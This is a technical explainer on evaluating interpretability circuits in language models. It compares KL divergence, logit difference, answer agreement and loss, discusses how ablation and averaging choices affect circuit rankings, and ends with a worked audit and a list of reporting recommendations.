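Reversals were more frequent among circuits found by automated searches. The researchers ran four methods 30 times per task: EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which trains a mask over edges. They compared circuits of equal size from the same method. In the ordinary models under resampling, the circuit with lower agreement had the better KL divergence score in 13.2% of pairs for Edge-SP, 15.9% for EAP, 20.6% for ACDC and 24.4% for EAP-IG. The rate across all four methods was 18.0%, compared with 16.4% for logit difference and 17.6% for probability difference.

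The higher rates are probably due to the circuits being more alike. The edited IOI circuits ranged from nearly perfect to heavily damaged, with average agreement falling from 99% after one edit to 48% after replacing three-quarters of the edges. Any sensible metric can tell most of those apart. EAP-IG's IOI circuits differed much less, averaging 98% agreement, and KL divergence reversed 27.8% of those pairs. It reversed a similar share, 25.7%, among edited IOI circuits with just one edge changed, which averaged 99% agreement. The reversal rate therefore depends on the circuits being compared as well as on the metric.

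Choosing circuits by KL divergence also reduced agreement less in these collections. The median drop was 0.67 points, and only 36 of the 959 reversals had a drop of five points or more. Among pairs with different agreement, the circuit with lower KL divergence had the higher agreement nearly four times out of five.

### Whether a reversal is a mistake

Calling these pairs misrankings assumes that answer agreement, itself an accuracy-based metric, gives the right order. As an example, we can test two circuits on the two example prompts from earlier. The full model's logits for "Mary", "John" and "the" are 5, 2 and 1 on the first prompt, and 2.1, 2.0 and 0 on the close prompt.

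| | What it does | Average KL divergence | Answer agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit D | Halves every logit on both prompts | 0.09 | 100% |
| Circuit E | Matches the first prompt exactly and swaps the names' logits on the close one | 0.002 | 50% |

Circuit E scores far better on KL divergence, while circuit D scores better on agreement. The study would count this as a failure of KL divergence. A reader who wants to explain the model's probabilities could equally call it a failure of the agreement metric, because circuit D gets a perfect agreement score even though its probabilities are much less accurate.

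The researchers acknowledge that the two measures may rank circuits differently. They defend agreement because a circuit should at least reproduce the model's behaviour, and because agreement generally fell as they replaced more of a known circuit. These reasons make agreement a reasonable test, but KL divergence would presumably pass the same check, so they don't show that agreement should decide when the two conflict.

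The greater-than results need to be considered separately because they use task accuracy as the measure. A reversal in the ranking there may only reflect the difference between doing the task and resembling the model.

### How much could be sampling noise

The researchers ran each of the 100 test prompts with replacement values from three other prompts, for 300 runs per circuit. On IOI, greater-than and docstring, each run accounts for a third of a percentage point of agreement, so the median drop of 0.67 points among the search results equals two runs.

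Suppose two circuits match the model equally often in the long run, but on eight of the 300 runs in this test, one matches and the other doesn't. If either circuit is equally likely to be the one that matches on each of those eight runs, the runs split four to four only 27% of the time. The other 73% of the time, one circuit leads by at least two runs, or 0.67 percentage points. The true noise is probably greater, because three runs on the same prompt are not independent.

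Even a five-point gap can be uncertain for badly damaged circuits. If two circuits each match the model half the time and their failures are uncorrelated, the standard error of the difference is between 4 and 7 points, depending on how much results vary across the three runs of each prompt. The study describes a bootstrap method for estimating uncertainty but reports its reversal rates without intervals.

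Noise could also affect the continuous scores. They come from a different set of 100 prompts, so the resampling results hold the ablation fixed but not the prompts. A useful baseline would rank the circuits by agreement on each set and count how often the order changes. Since the metric would be the same, any reversals would come from the choice of prompts.

### How much changes with the ablation

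The choice of ablation made far more difference than the choice of metric. The researchers rescored the same edited circuits after replacing the excluded signals with averages or zeros, but always measured agreement under resampling. The table shows the share of pairs with a reversal.

| Task and metric | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, KL divergence | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
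| Greater-than, logit difference | 9.2% | 11.1% | 24.6% |
| IOI, KL divergence | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| IOI, logit difference | 2.9% | 8.3% | 78.7% |
| All fourteen tasks, KL divergence | 3.7% | 8.3% | 33.0% |
| All fourteen tasks, logit difference | 6.1% | 7.8% | 18.6% |
| All fourteen tasks, probability difference | 5.2% | 7.8% | 24.9% |

Under resampling, changing the metric moves the overall rate by at most 2.4 percentage points. With KL divergence, switching from resampling to zero ablation raises it by 29 points. Sampling noise can't explain this increase, because the circuits, prompts and agreement scores are the same in every column. The losses are also much larger, averaging 25.5 points for the greater-than reversals under KL divergence and zero ablation.

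No metric was consistently the most robust to zero ablation. KL divergence was less robust than logit difference on greater-than but much more robust on IOI. Logit difference's 78.7% rate on IOI is far worse than choosing at random, so under zero ablation it systematically gave better scores to circuits with lower agreement under resampling.

A reversal in the mean or zero columns doesn't show that two metrics disagree, because the score and the reference it is compared with come from different ablations. Suppose that "Mary" and "John" are the only possible tokens and that the full model puts "Mary" ahead by 3. Circuit F contains a head that adds 3.5 to Mary's lead, but only if a component outside the circuit supplies its usual constant signal. Circuit G contains a different head that adds 0.3 and doesn't need the signal. The rest of each circuit puts "John" ahead by 0.5.

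| | F: Mary's lead | F: KL divergence | G: Mary's lead | G: KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling (signal kept) | 3 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.60 |
| Zero ablation (signal lost) | −0.5 | 0.76 | −0.2 | 0.60 |

Under resampling, circuit F is better than G by both KL divergence and agreement. Under zero ablation, G has the lower KL divergence, but the circuits tie on agreement because neither gives the model's answer. The two metrics never rank the circuits in opposite orders under the same ablation. They do so only if we compare KL divergence under zero ablation with agreement under resampling.

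The same problem limits what the study can conclude from cases where all three metrics pointed the wrong way. Among the edited circuits, this happened in 5,809 of 151,605 comparisons in ordinary models (2,378 with a loss of at least five points) and 14,864 of 467,958 on InterpBench (6,851 with a loss of at least five points). Among the search results, it happened in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons in ordinary models (144 with a loss of at least five points) and 3,019 of 45,267 on InterpBench (150 with a loss of at least five points).

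The study therefore argues that changing the formula doesn't solve the problem. That is correct, but these counts combine all three ablations, and the three scores for each comparison come from the same runs. If zero ablation disables a circuit, all three metrics measure the disabled circuit's output. Their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among three separate experiments would be.

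### Why a different ablation can require a different circuit

Miller and colleagues demonstrate the effect of ablation in a toy transformer compiled from a short program, so they know what each part does. At each position in a string, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only the position of each character. Resampling preserves this information, because the edge's value at a given position is the same for every string, but zero ablation destroys it. The edge is therefore essential under zero ablation but unnecessary under resampling.

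The ablation used to define the correct circuit changes how well a search method appears to work. Conmy and colleagues tested three search methods that resample or approximate resampling, but used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer, and all three seemed to make errors. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on edges and used the resampling circuit as the correct answer. All three methods then recovered that circuit perfectly.

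Other details of the ablation affect the score. The published IOI circuit recovered substantially more of the logit difference when Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of whole nodes. Its score fell when they ablated every token position instead of respecting the positions specified in the circuit. The version closest to the original hypothesis, with specific edges at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%. Using more prompts to calculate the mean values also raised the score.

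This problem affects accuracy-based metrics just as much. In one task, Pythia 2.8B predicts which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model leaves accuracy at about 33%, the rate expected from guessing. Resampling the whole model reduces it to 0%, because the replacement values come from a prompt about an athlete in another sport and the model outputs that sport instead. A circuit with 20% accuracy would therefore score below the fully ablated model under mean ablation but above it under resampling.

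### Restoring some of the original signals

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* attributes ranking reversals to what it calls context distortion. Components inside a circuit take some of their input from outside it, and ablation changes that input. A circuit may score well because it is robust to the replacement values, even if another circuit better reproduces the model.

To test this, the researchers chose 100 pairs of circuits from the search results. The circuits in each pair differed by at least 0.5 points of agreement, and the one with lower agreement had the better KL score on both sets of prompts. Half of the pairs came from ordinary models and half from InterpBench. Fifty pairs used resampling, 25 used mean ablation and 25 used zero ablation.

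The researchers then restored some of the excluded connections to their values in the full model on the same prompt. They tried ten random selections at each of five sizes, from 80% down to 5% of the components that receive excluded signals. A restoration counted as successful if the circuit that originally had higher agreement got the better KL score on both sets of prompts.

At least one restoration succeeded for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that involved resampling. In 60 pairs, a selection at the 5% level was enough. The first successes at that level restored a median of 17 connections into a single component. A small part of the replaced context can therefore determine which of two circuits gets the better KL score.

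It is less clear that distorted context caused the original reversals. The search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 99.5% of the time. The second set of prompts rules out many one-off successes, but it doesn't show that the restored signals were the ones responsible for the reversals. The researchers didn't run matched random controls or test whether the location of the restored signals mattered. A control could apply the same search to pairs that KL divergence and agreement rank in the same order. If restoration reversed nearly all of those too, the 96% figure would mainly show that KL rankings of similar circuits are easy to change.

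The study also kept the original agreement scores instead of remeasuring agreement after the restoration. Restoring the signals may have changed which circuit matched the model more often, in which case KL divergence and agreement could still disagree. The experiment is therefore good evidence that KL rankings are sensitive to context, but weaker evidence that distortion explains why they conflict with agreement rankings.

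### A ratio of means or a mean of ratios

The way a study averages over prompts can also change a score. The 87% score for the IOI circuit is the circuit's average logit difference divided by the model's. Miller and colleagues instead calculated the percentage for each prompt and then averaged the percentages, which gave a substantially higher score for the same circuit.

Most of the problems come from prompts on which the model barely favors one answer, as in the patching experiments by Makelov and colleagues. In this example, each circuit's logit difference is off by exactly 1 on every prompt.

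| Logit difference | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Ratio of means | Mean of ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4 | 4 | 0.1 | | |
| Circuit H | 3 | 3 | 1.1 | 88% | 417% |
| Circuit I | 3 | 3 | −0.9 | 63% | −250% |

On the third prompt, dividing by 0.1 turns an error of 1 into one of 1,000 percentage points, which dominates the mean of ratios. Miller and colleagues found real outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the IOI circuit matches the model on average but fails to match it on many individual prompts.

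*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* argues that most of this variation is harmless. The researchers measured *unfaithfulness*, the absolute difference between 1 and the share of the behaviour recovered. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, they found a separate circuit for each prompt, so a poor score couldn't come from averaging a circuit over unlike prompts. One prompt still had an unfaithfulness of about 20. Its unfaithfulness was only 0.27 with a 31-edge circuit and rose to around 80 at some larger sizes.

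These extreme scores occurred mostly on prompts where the denominator, the model's own behaviour, was close to zero. The gap between circuit and model before division tended to be smaller on those prompts. This supports the researchers' view that extreme scores come largely from the division and not from unusually bad circuits.

They distinguish two ways of averaging unfaithfulness over prompts. The outer average is the mean of the scores for each prompt, so circuit H scores (0.25 + 0.25 + 10) ÷ 3 = 3.5. The inner average adds up the behaviour over all prompts before dividing, and gives H 0.12. They recommend the inner average, partly because search methods also add up each edge's effect over prompts and partly because it penalises circuits less when the model's behaviour is weak.

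However, errors in opposite directions cancel in the inner average. If the model's logit difference is 4 on two prompts and the circuit's is 1 on one and 7 on the other, the circuit recovers 100% by this measure even though it is off by 3 on each prompt. Averaging the absolute gap in logits avoids both problems, giving 1 for circuits H and I and 3 for the circuit whose errors cancel.

The choice of average can also create an apparent conflict with accuracy. On the third prompt, where the two names are nearly tied, circuit I picks the wrong one. The inner average gives that prompt little weight, while answer agreement weights all prompts equally.

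### Mean loss and median loss

A mean can also combine a large effect on a few tokens with almost no effect on the rest. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, found a clear example in OLMoE. Each layer has 64 small networks called experts in place of a single MLP, and a router chooses eight of them for each token. They removed the active experts one at a time, starting with the one the router weighted most, and measured the change in loss at 500 token positions in Wikipedia text.

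Removing seven of the eight experts in the last layer raised the mean loss by 0.43 nats but the median by less than 0.02, so the experts look important if judged by the mean but seem nearly unnecessary if judged by the median. At the 95th percentile the increase was 2.63 nats, so the probability of the correct token fell to about one-fourteenth of its original value.

A twenty-token example can reproduce this pattern. If one ablation raises the loss by 0.01 on 17 tokens and by 2.8 on the other three, the mean increase is 0.43 and the median is 0.01. If another ablation raises the loss by 0.2 on every token, the mean and median are both 0.2. The first ablation is more harmful by the mean but less harmful by the median, even though both measure the increase in loss.

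Accuracy limits how much any one token can affect the score. In the first ablation, the three badly affected tokens can lower accuracy by at most 15 percentage points, however high their loss becomes, and they might not lower it at all if the model was already wrong on them. Engmann and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, so their result doesn't show whether OLMoE's answers stayed the same. But it does show that a large mean loss with a small change in accuracy need not involve an amplifying layer or a confidence neuron, because the damage may be concentrated in a few tokens.

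The median isn't a general replacement for the mean, because it hides the tokens for which the experts matter most. Reporting the mean, the median and the 95th percentile together would reveal the pattern.

### Isolating a disagreement between metrics

A researcher who finds that loss and accuracy rank two circuits differently can rule out the other explanations in this order:

1. **Fix the ablation.** Run both circuits with the same kind of ablation, the same units (nodes or edges), the same token positions and the same replacement values. Save the full list of logits from each run and calculate every metric from it.
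2. **Fix the prompts.** Calculate the loss-based and accuracy-based metrics on the same prompts, then repeat the comparison on a new set. If either metric changes its order on the new prompts, the circuits may be too similar to rank.
3. **Fix the target.** Compare KL divergence with answer agreement, or loss with task accuracy. Before using the logit difference to measure resemblance, replace it with the absolute gap from the full model's value.
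4. **Fix the averaging.** Use the same prompt weights for each metric, and check whether a few prompts decide the order. For a normalised score, compare the ratio of means with the average absolute gap.
5. **Compare the metrics prompt by prompt.** If the conflict remains, look at the full model's margin wherever the circuits give different answers. A real disagreement should come from close prompts, from prompts with large margins, or from both.

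Repeating all five steps under a second ablation then shows whether the disagreement depends on how the researcher removed the rest of the model.

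## Which metric supports which claim about a circuit

A score supports a claim only if the score would have been different had the claim been false. For example, logit difference can't show that a circuit completes a sentence with "Mary", because the score could be the same if the circuit completed it with "the". The table matches six common claims to metrics that can test them.

| Claim | Metric | Reason |
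|---|---|---|
| The circuit is enough to give the model's answer | Answer agreement over the full vocabulary | Only the top token matters, and a short list of candidates could hide a third token that beats them all |
| The circuit accounts for the model's preference between two answers | Logit difference, scored by its distance from the model's | The subtraction removes effects common to both answers, and the distance counts overshoot as an error |
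| The circuit reproduces the model's output | KL divergence from the model | It covers every token and is zero only if the two distributions are identical |
| The circuit predicts text as well as the model | Cross-entropy loss on ordinary text | It compares predictions with the words that came next, so a circuit gets credit for beating the model |
| The circuit explains the model's mistakes | Error agreement, reported beside correct agreement | An average over all prompts mostly reflects the ones the model gets right |
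| This component does nothing on these prompts | KL divergence after ablating it alone and together with possible backups | Any change in the output counts, and joint ablation reveals compensation |

A circuit with zero KL divergence on every prompt has the same probabilities as the model, so it passes all the other tests of a circuit in the table. The narrower claims can still be true of a circuit with high KL divergence. For example, Circuit A halves every logit but still gives all the model's answers. A low average KL divergence doesn't prove the narrower claims. By the bound derived earlier, a divergence of 0.02 on a prompt guarantees that the circuit gives the model's answer only if the probabilities of the model's top two tokens differ by more than 0.2.

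For the preference between two answers, the distance can be the absolute gap between the circuit's logit difference and the model's, averaged over prompts. Shi and colleagues define faithfulness this way, or with the square of the gap. The gap is in logits, so readers also need the model's average logit difference to judge its size. A gap of 1 is small if the model's logit difference is 10 and large if it is 1.5.

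*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* proposes reporting error agreement together with the share of the model's errors on which the circuit gives any wrong answer. If a circuit is wrong on 70% of the model's errors and gives the same wrong answer as the model on 50%, it gives a different wrong answer on 20% and the correct answer on 30%. When there are only two candidate answers, only one can be wrong, so the two shares are equal.

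A claim that a component does nothing depends on very small scores, so it needs the most careful arithmetic. When Yang and colleagues scored single edges in 32-bit arithmetic, the errors were mostly in KL divergences below about one millionth, and they did not change which 1,000 edges scored highest. In 16-bit arithmetic on GPT-2 medium, however, only 38% of the edges that the standard calculation placed in the top 1,000 belonged there.

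### Logit difference or KL divergence as the default

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics, since this takes little extra compute once the model has run, and trusting logit difference most when the metrics disagree. They favor logit difference mainly because it measures each component's partial contribution. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also describes logit difference as the usual recommendation.

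Conmy and colleagues prefer KL divergence for ACDC because it needs no labelled answers and doesn't improve when a circuit overshoots the full model. This is compatible with the recommendation to use logit difference, which is better for measuring how much one head contributes to a known choice, because KL divergence is better for a different job, deciding whether a search has damaged the model's output.

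Heimersheim and Nanda call negative components an unsolved problem for judging circuits, and mention KL divergence as a proposed remedy. Measuring how far the circuit's logit difference is from the full model's also helps, but the effects of omitting helpful and harmful components can still cancel.

A practical objection to KL divergence is that it sometimes comes out infinite. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found this in Pythia-160M, where some probabilities were so small that the computer rounded them to zero. The study therefore reports logit difference for tasks with single-token answers and probability difference for the rest, although its KL experiments led to similar conclusions. The infinite values come from the calculation rather than the metric, since log-probabilities computed directly from the logits stay finite. In one 16-bit comparison by Yang and colleagues,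 a PyTorch function returned infinity for at least 97% of tokens, while their logit-based formula never did.

### Whether the metrics agree on a finished circuit

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory experiments, which look for the parts of a circuit, from confirmatory ones, which test a finished circuit by replacing everything outside it. They advise against accuracy for exploration but accept it for confirmation, because getting the answer right is in some sense what researchers care about. They also think the choice of metric matters less for confirmation, because the question is roughly yes or no and so "all metrics should agree".

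Later evidence supports this when one circuit is clearly better than another. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* compared the published circuits for four tasks with edited versions of the same size. Under resampling, the circuit with the better KL divergence did worse on the behavioural test in only 31 of 630 comparisons, and in all 31 the difference on that test was less than five percentage points.

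The expectation fails for circuits that capture only part of a behaviour. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* tested the published IOI and docstring circuits under resampling. The IOI circuit recovered 64% of the model's logit difference, and the paper's figures imply that it chose the same one of two names as the model on about 91% of prompts. The docstring circuit recovered more of the model's margin, 77%, but chose the same one of 14 arguments as the model on only about 44% of prompts. Some of this contrast comes from the number of candidates, since guessing would match the model half the time on IOI and about 7% of the time on docstring. Even so, a researcher who saw only the docstring circuit's margin would think its answers matched the model's much more often than they do.

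Loss-based and accuracy-based metrics have to agree on a circuit that reproduces every one of the model's logits, and they usually agree on one that can't do the task at all. Many published circuits fall between these extremes, so a disagreement is a reason to narrow the claim. Accuracy can confirm that a circuit can do the task, but not that it matches the model's confidence or makes the same mistakes.

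Heimersheim and Nanda are right that agreement among several metrics is stronger evidence than any single result, but it adds only limited support if the scores come from the same run.

### Performance and distance in the MIB benchmark

Mueller and colleagues use logit difference in their benchmark, MIB, as Zhang and Nanda recommend. They add that "no choice of *m* is perfect", where *m* is the metric, because the metric helps define the task.

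Let f(C_k) be the share of the logit difference recovered by C_k, a circuit with at most a share k of the model's edges. The formulas for the *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) and *circuit-model distance* (CMD) are then:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

A higher CPR is better, and the best CMD is zero. CPR suits claims about which components help with a task, and CMD suits claims about how the model behaves. In Mueller and colleagues' tests, a method that trains a mask to preserve the model's behaviour was competitive on CMD but less so on CPR.

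Both measures depend mostly on large circuits, because half of the size range lies between the two largest sizes tested, 50% and 100% of the edges. If a method's circuits recover nothing at sizes up to 50% and the full model recovers everything, the distance is 1 over the first half of the range and falls steadily to 0 over the second. The CMD is then 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Random circuits also scored 0.75 on IOI in GPT-2 small.

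Suppose that a method's circuits recover nothing up to 1% of the edges and match the model perfectly from 2% upwards. The CMD is only about 0.01. The best methods scored between 0.01 and 0.03 on IOI, so a method can score that well even if its small circuits don't work at all. Heimersheim and Nanda consider it more impressive to recover 80% of performance with 1% of the components than 90% with 10%, but performance at 1% barely affects the two areas. The areas are useful for comparing search methods, but to support a claim about one small circuit, we need the value of f at that circuit's size.

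### From a pattern of scores to a likely cause

When metrics disagree, the pattern of disagreement suggests what to test next. The causes in the table are hypotheses, because several causes can produce the same pattern.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference falls, answers stay the same | An amplifying layer is missing, or all the logits have shrunk | Track the answer's lead after each layer, and fit a temperature |
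| Loss rises, answers stay the same | The circuit lacks confidence control, or the damage is concentrated in a few tokens | Fit a temperature, and compare the mean and median change in loss |
| KL divergence is low, answers change | The model's top two tokens were nearly tied | Check the full model's margin on the prompts where the answer changed |
| Logit difference stays the same, a third token wins | The circuit lacks components that promote both answers together | Check each answer's log-probability, then restore components that raise both |
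| The score exceeds 100% | The circuit lacks negative components, normalisation has amplified the rest, or the model's own score is near zero on some prompts | Restore known negative heads, fix the normalisation, and use the absolute gap |

For the first pattern, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest path patching, which replaces only the signal that one component sends to another. Suppose head A influences the model's output and a later head B takes A's output as input. B might only pass on A's signal, or A might act on the model's output directly while B strengthens the effect. Patching whole components can't distinguish these cases, but replacing only the direct path from A to the model's output can, because this has an effect only in the second case.

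Scores above 100% can also occur because ablation removes distractions. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models further to concentrate a behaviour in fewer components, gives this explanation for circuits that recover more than the full logit difference. On its grammatical agreement task, the circuits had a median accuracy of 77.7%, compared with 76.4% for the original model. They also had the highest median KL divergence of the four tasks, at 0.254, compared with 0.048 to 0.089 for the others. The circuits that outperformed the original model therefore matched probabilities relatively poorly, but the comparison is indirect because the KL divergence is from the further-trained model, not the original.

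### A worked audit

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher has found an IOI circuit containing 5% of a model's edges and tests it on 1,000 new prompts. They resample everything outside the circuit from prompts with three unrelated names. The full model answers 900 prompts correctly, with an average logit difference of 4.0 and a loss of 0.40. Ablating everything gives a logit difference of 0 and a loss of 6.0.

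The circuit gives the model's top token on 93% of the prompts, and its average KL divergence is 0.30. Its logit difference is 2.4, which is 60% of the model's. Its loss is 0.68, compared with 0.40 for the full model, so it recovers 95% of the loss gap. That percentage is high mainly because the ablated model's loss is so large that the increase from 0.40 to 0.68 is a small fraction of the gap.

The researcher has already fixed the ablation and the averaging, so those can't explain the disagreement. They repeat the test on another 1,000 prompts and get almost the same four scores. They also test 100 random circuits with the same number of edges of each type. The best of these gives the model's top token on only 8% of prompts, so the original circuit's size doesn't explain its success.

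Next, they examine the 70 prompts on which the circuit and model disagree. Most are close calls, with the model's margin below 0.5 on 60 of them. Across the whole test set, 150 prompts have margins that small, and the circuit matches the model on 90 of those (60%). It matches the model on 840 of the other 850 (99%).

The model answers 900 prompts correctly and 100 incorrectly. On the 100 it gets wrong, the circuit makes the same mistake on 50, makes a different one on 20 and answers 30 correctly. The circuit also changes 20 of the model's 900 correct answers, which brings the total to 70 disagreements. The overall agreement of 93% thus combines 98% agreement on the model's correct answers with only 50% on its errors.

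The logit difference is lower and the loss is higher, but most answers are unchanged, which suggests that the circuit may lack a component that amplifies the logit difference or that its confidence has changed. The researcher finds, on a separate set of prompts, that a temperature of 0.6 brings the circuit closest to the model. They then add two late MLP layers back to the circuit without temperature correction.

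| | Original circuit | With a temperature of 0.6 | With two late MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer agreement | 93% | 93% | 94% |
| Logit difference recovered | 60% | 100% | 95% |
| KL divergence | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Loss recovered | 95% | 99% | 99% |

Either change removes most of the KL divergence but barely affects the answers. Returning two other MLP layers raises the logit difference recovered by only one point, so adding just any two layers isn't enough. When the researcher forces the wrong name 1 logit ahead just before the two late layers, its lead grows to 1.6, which shows these layers strengthen whichever name is ahead.

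The researcher may now write: "On new IOI prompts, with everything outside the circuit resampled, the circuit is enough to give the model's top token 93% of the time, but it reproduces only half of the model's errors and omits two late layers that supply much of the model's confidence."

These scores don't show that the circuit explains 95% of the behaviour or that the two layers do nothing. They also don't show how the circuit finds the right name, which would require experiments on what each component detects and passes on.

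### What to report with a score

Other researchers can reinterpret a score only if they know how the study produced it. A report should state:

- which tokens count as possible answers, and how the study breaks ties
- what replaced the ablated signals, during both the search and the final test
- how the study averaged over prompts, and whether it did so before or after dividing
- the raw values for the circuit, the full model and the fully ablated model
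- the number format, and whether the study computed KL divergence from logits or from rounded probabilities

The ablation used in the search can change a circuit's score even when the final test stays the same. Mueller and colleagues tested all their circuits by inserting signals from other prompts. On IOI in GPT-2 small, circuits from edge attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 when the search also used signals from other prompts, 0.29 when it used averages, and 0.30 when it used learned constants.

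A random-component control shows how much of an effect comes from removing that many components of any kind. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, build this control into their measure of necessity:

necessity = (accuracy with random components ablated − accuracy with the circuit ablated) ÷ full model's accuracy

The random components come from outside the circuit and match its components in number and type. Li and Subramani tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks. When they built circuits from whole heads and MLP layers, necessity was clearly positive on five tasks but low on Boolean logic. Because the formula uses accuracy, it would not detect a component that changes only the model's confidence.

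Passing this control doesn't show that a circuit is specific to its task. Li and Subramani also ablated the circuits for the other five tasks. With EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating another task's circuit. With a second attribution method, the difference was 5.4 points. Many of the components were necessary for language processing in general, or at least for all six tasks. A claim that a circuit is *the* IOI circuit therefore needs other tasks' circuits as a control.

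Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific but much less consistent than circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers. Li and Subramani found a separate circuit for each prompt and measured the share of its units that appeared in at least half of the circuits for that task. With EAP-IG, the median share was 88.6% for heads and MLP layers and 3.9% for neurons.

Outperforming random circuits is weak evidence that a circuit is sufficient. Shi and colleagues found that the published IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits up to 90% of the full model's size. A random circuit that large can still lack an essential edge, so the result shows that the published circuits contain important edges but not that they are complete. Shi and colleagues also found that removing about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit and 50% from the greater-than circuit had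 little effect on faithfulness.

Necessity tests also need the fully ablated model for comparison. On the same two tasks, Shi and colleagues found that resampling the whole model did less damage than resampling only the circuit, possibly because the remaining components conflict with the resampled ones. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality. The anomaly disappeared under zero ablation, which is another reason to report the ablation method.

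An average also needs a confidence interval and a measure of spread. For the published IOI circuit under mean ablation, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* reports a gap of 84.3 percentage points between correct and error agreement, with a 95% interval from 82.0 to 86.6. The interval shows how precisely the study measured the gap, but not how much the circuit's match to the model varies from prompt to prompt. For logit difference and KL divergence, the median and the 5th and 95th percentiles would show that variation. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend keeping a table with a row for each experiment and a column for each metric. Publishing a similar table with a row for each prompt would let other researchers recalculate the averages and find the prompts on which the circuit fails.
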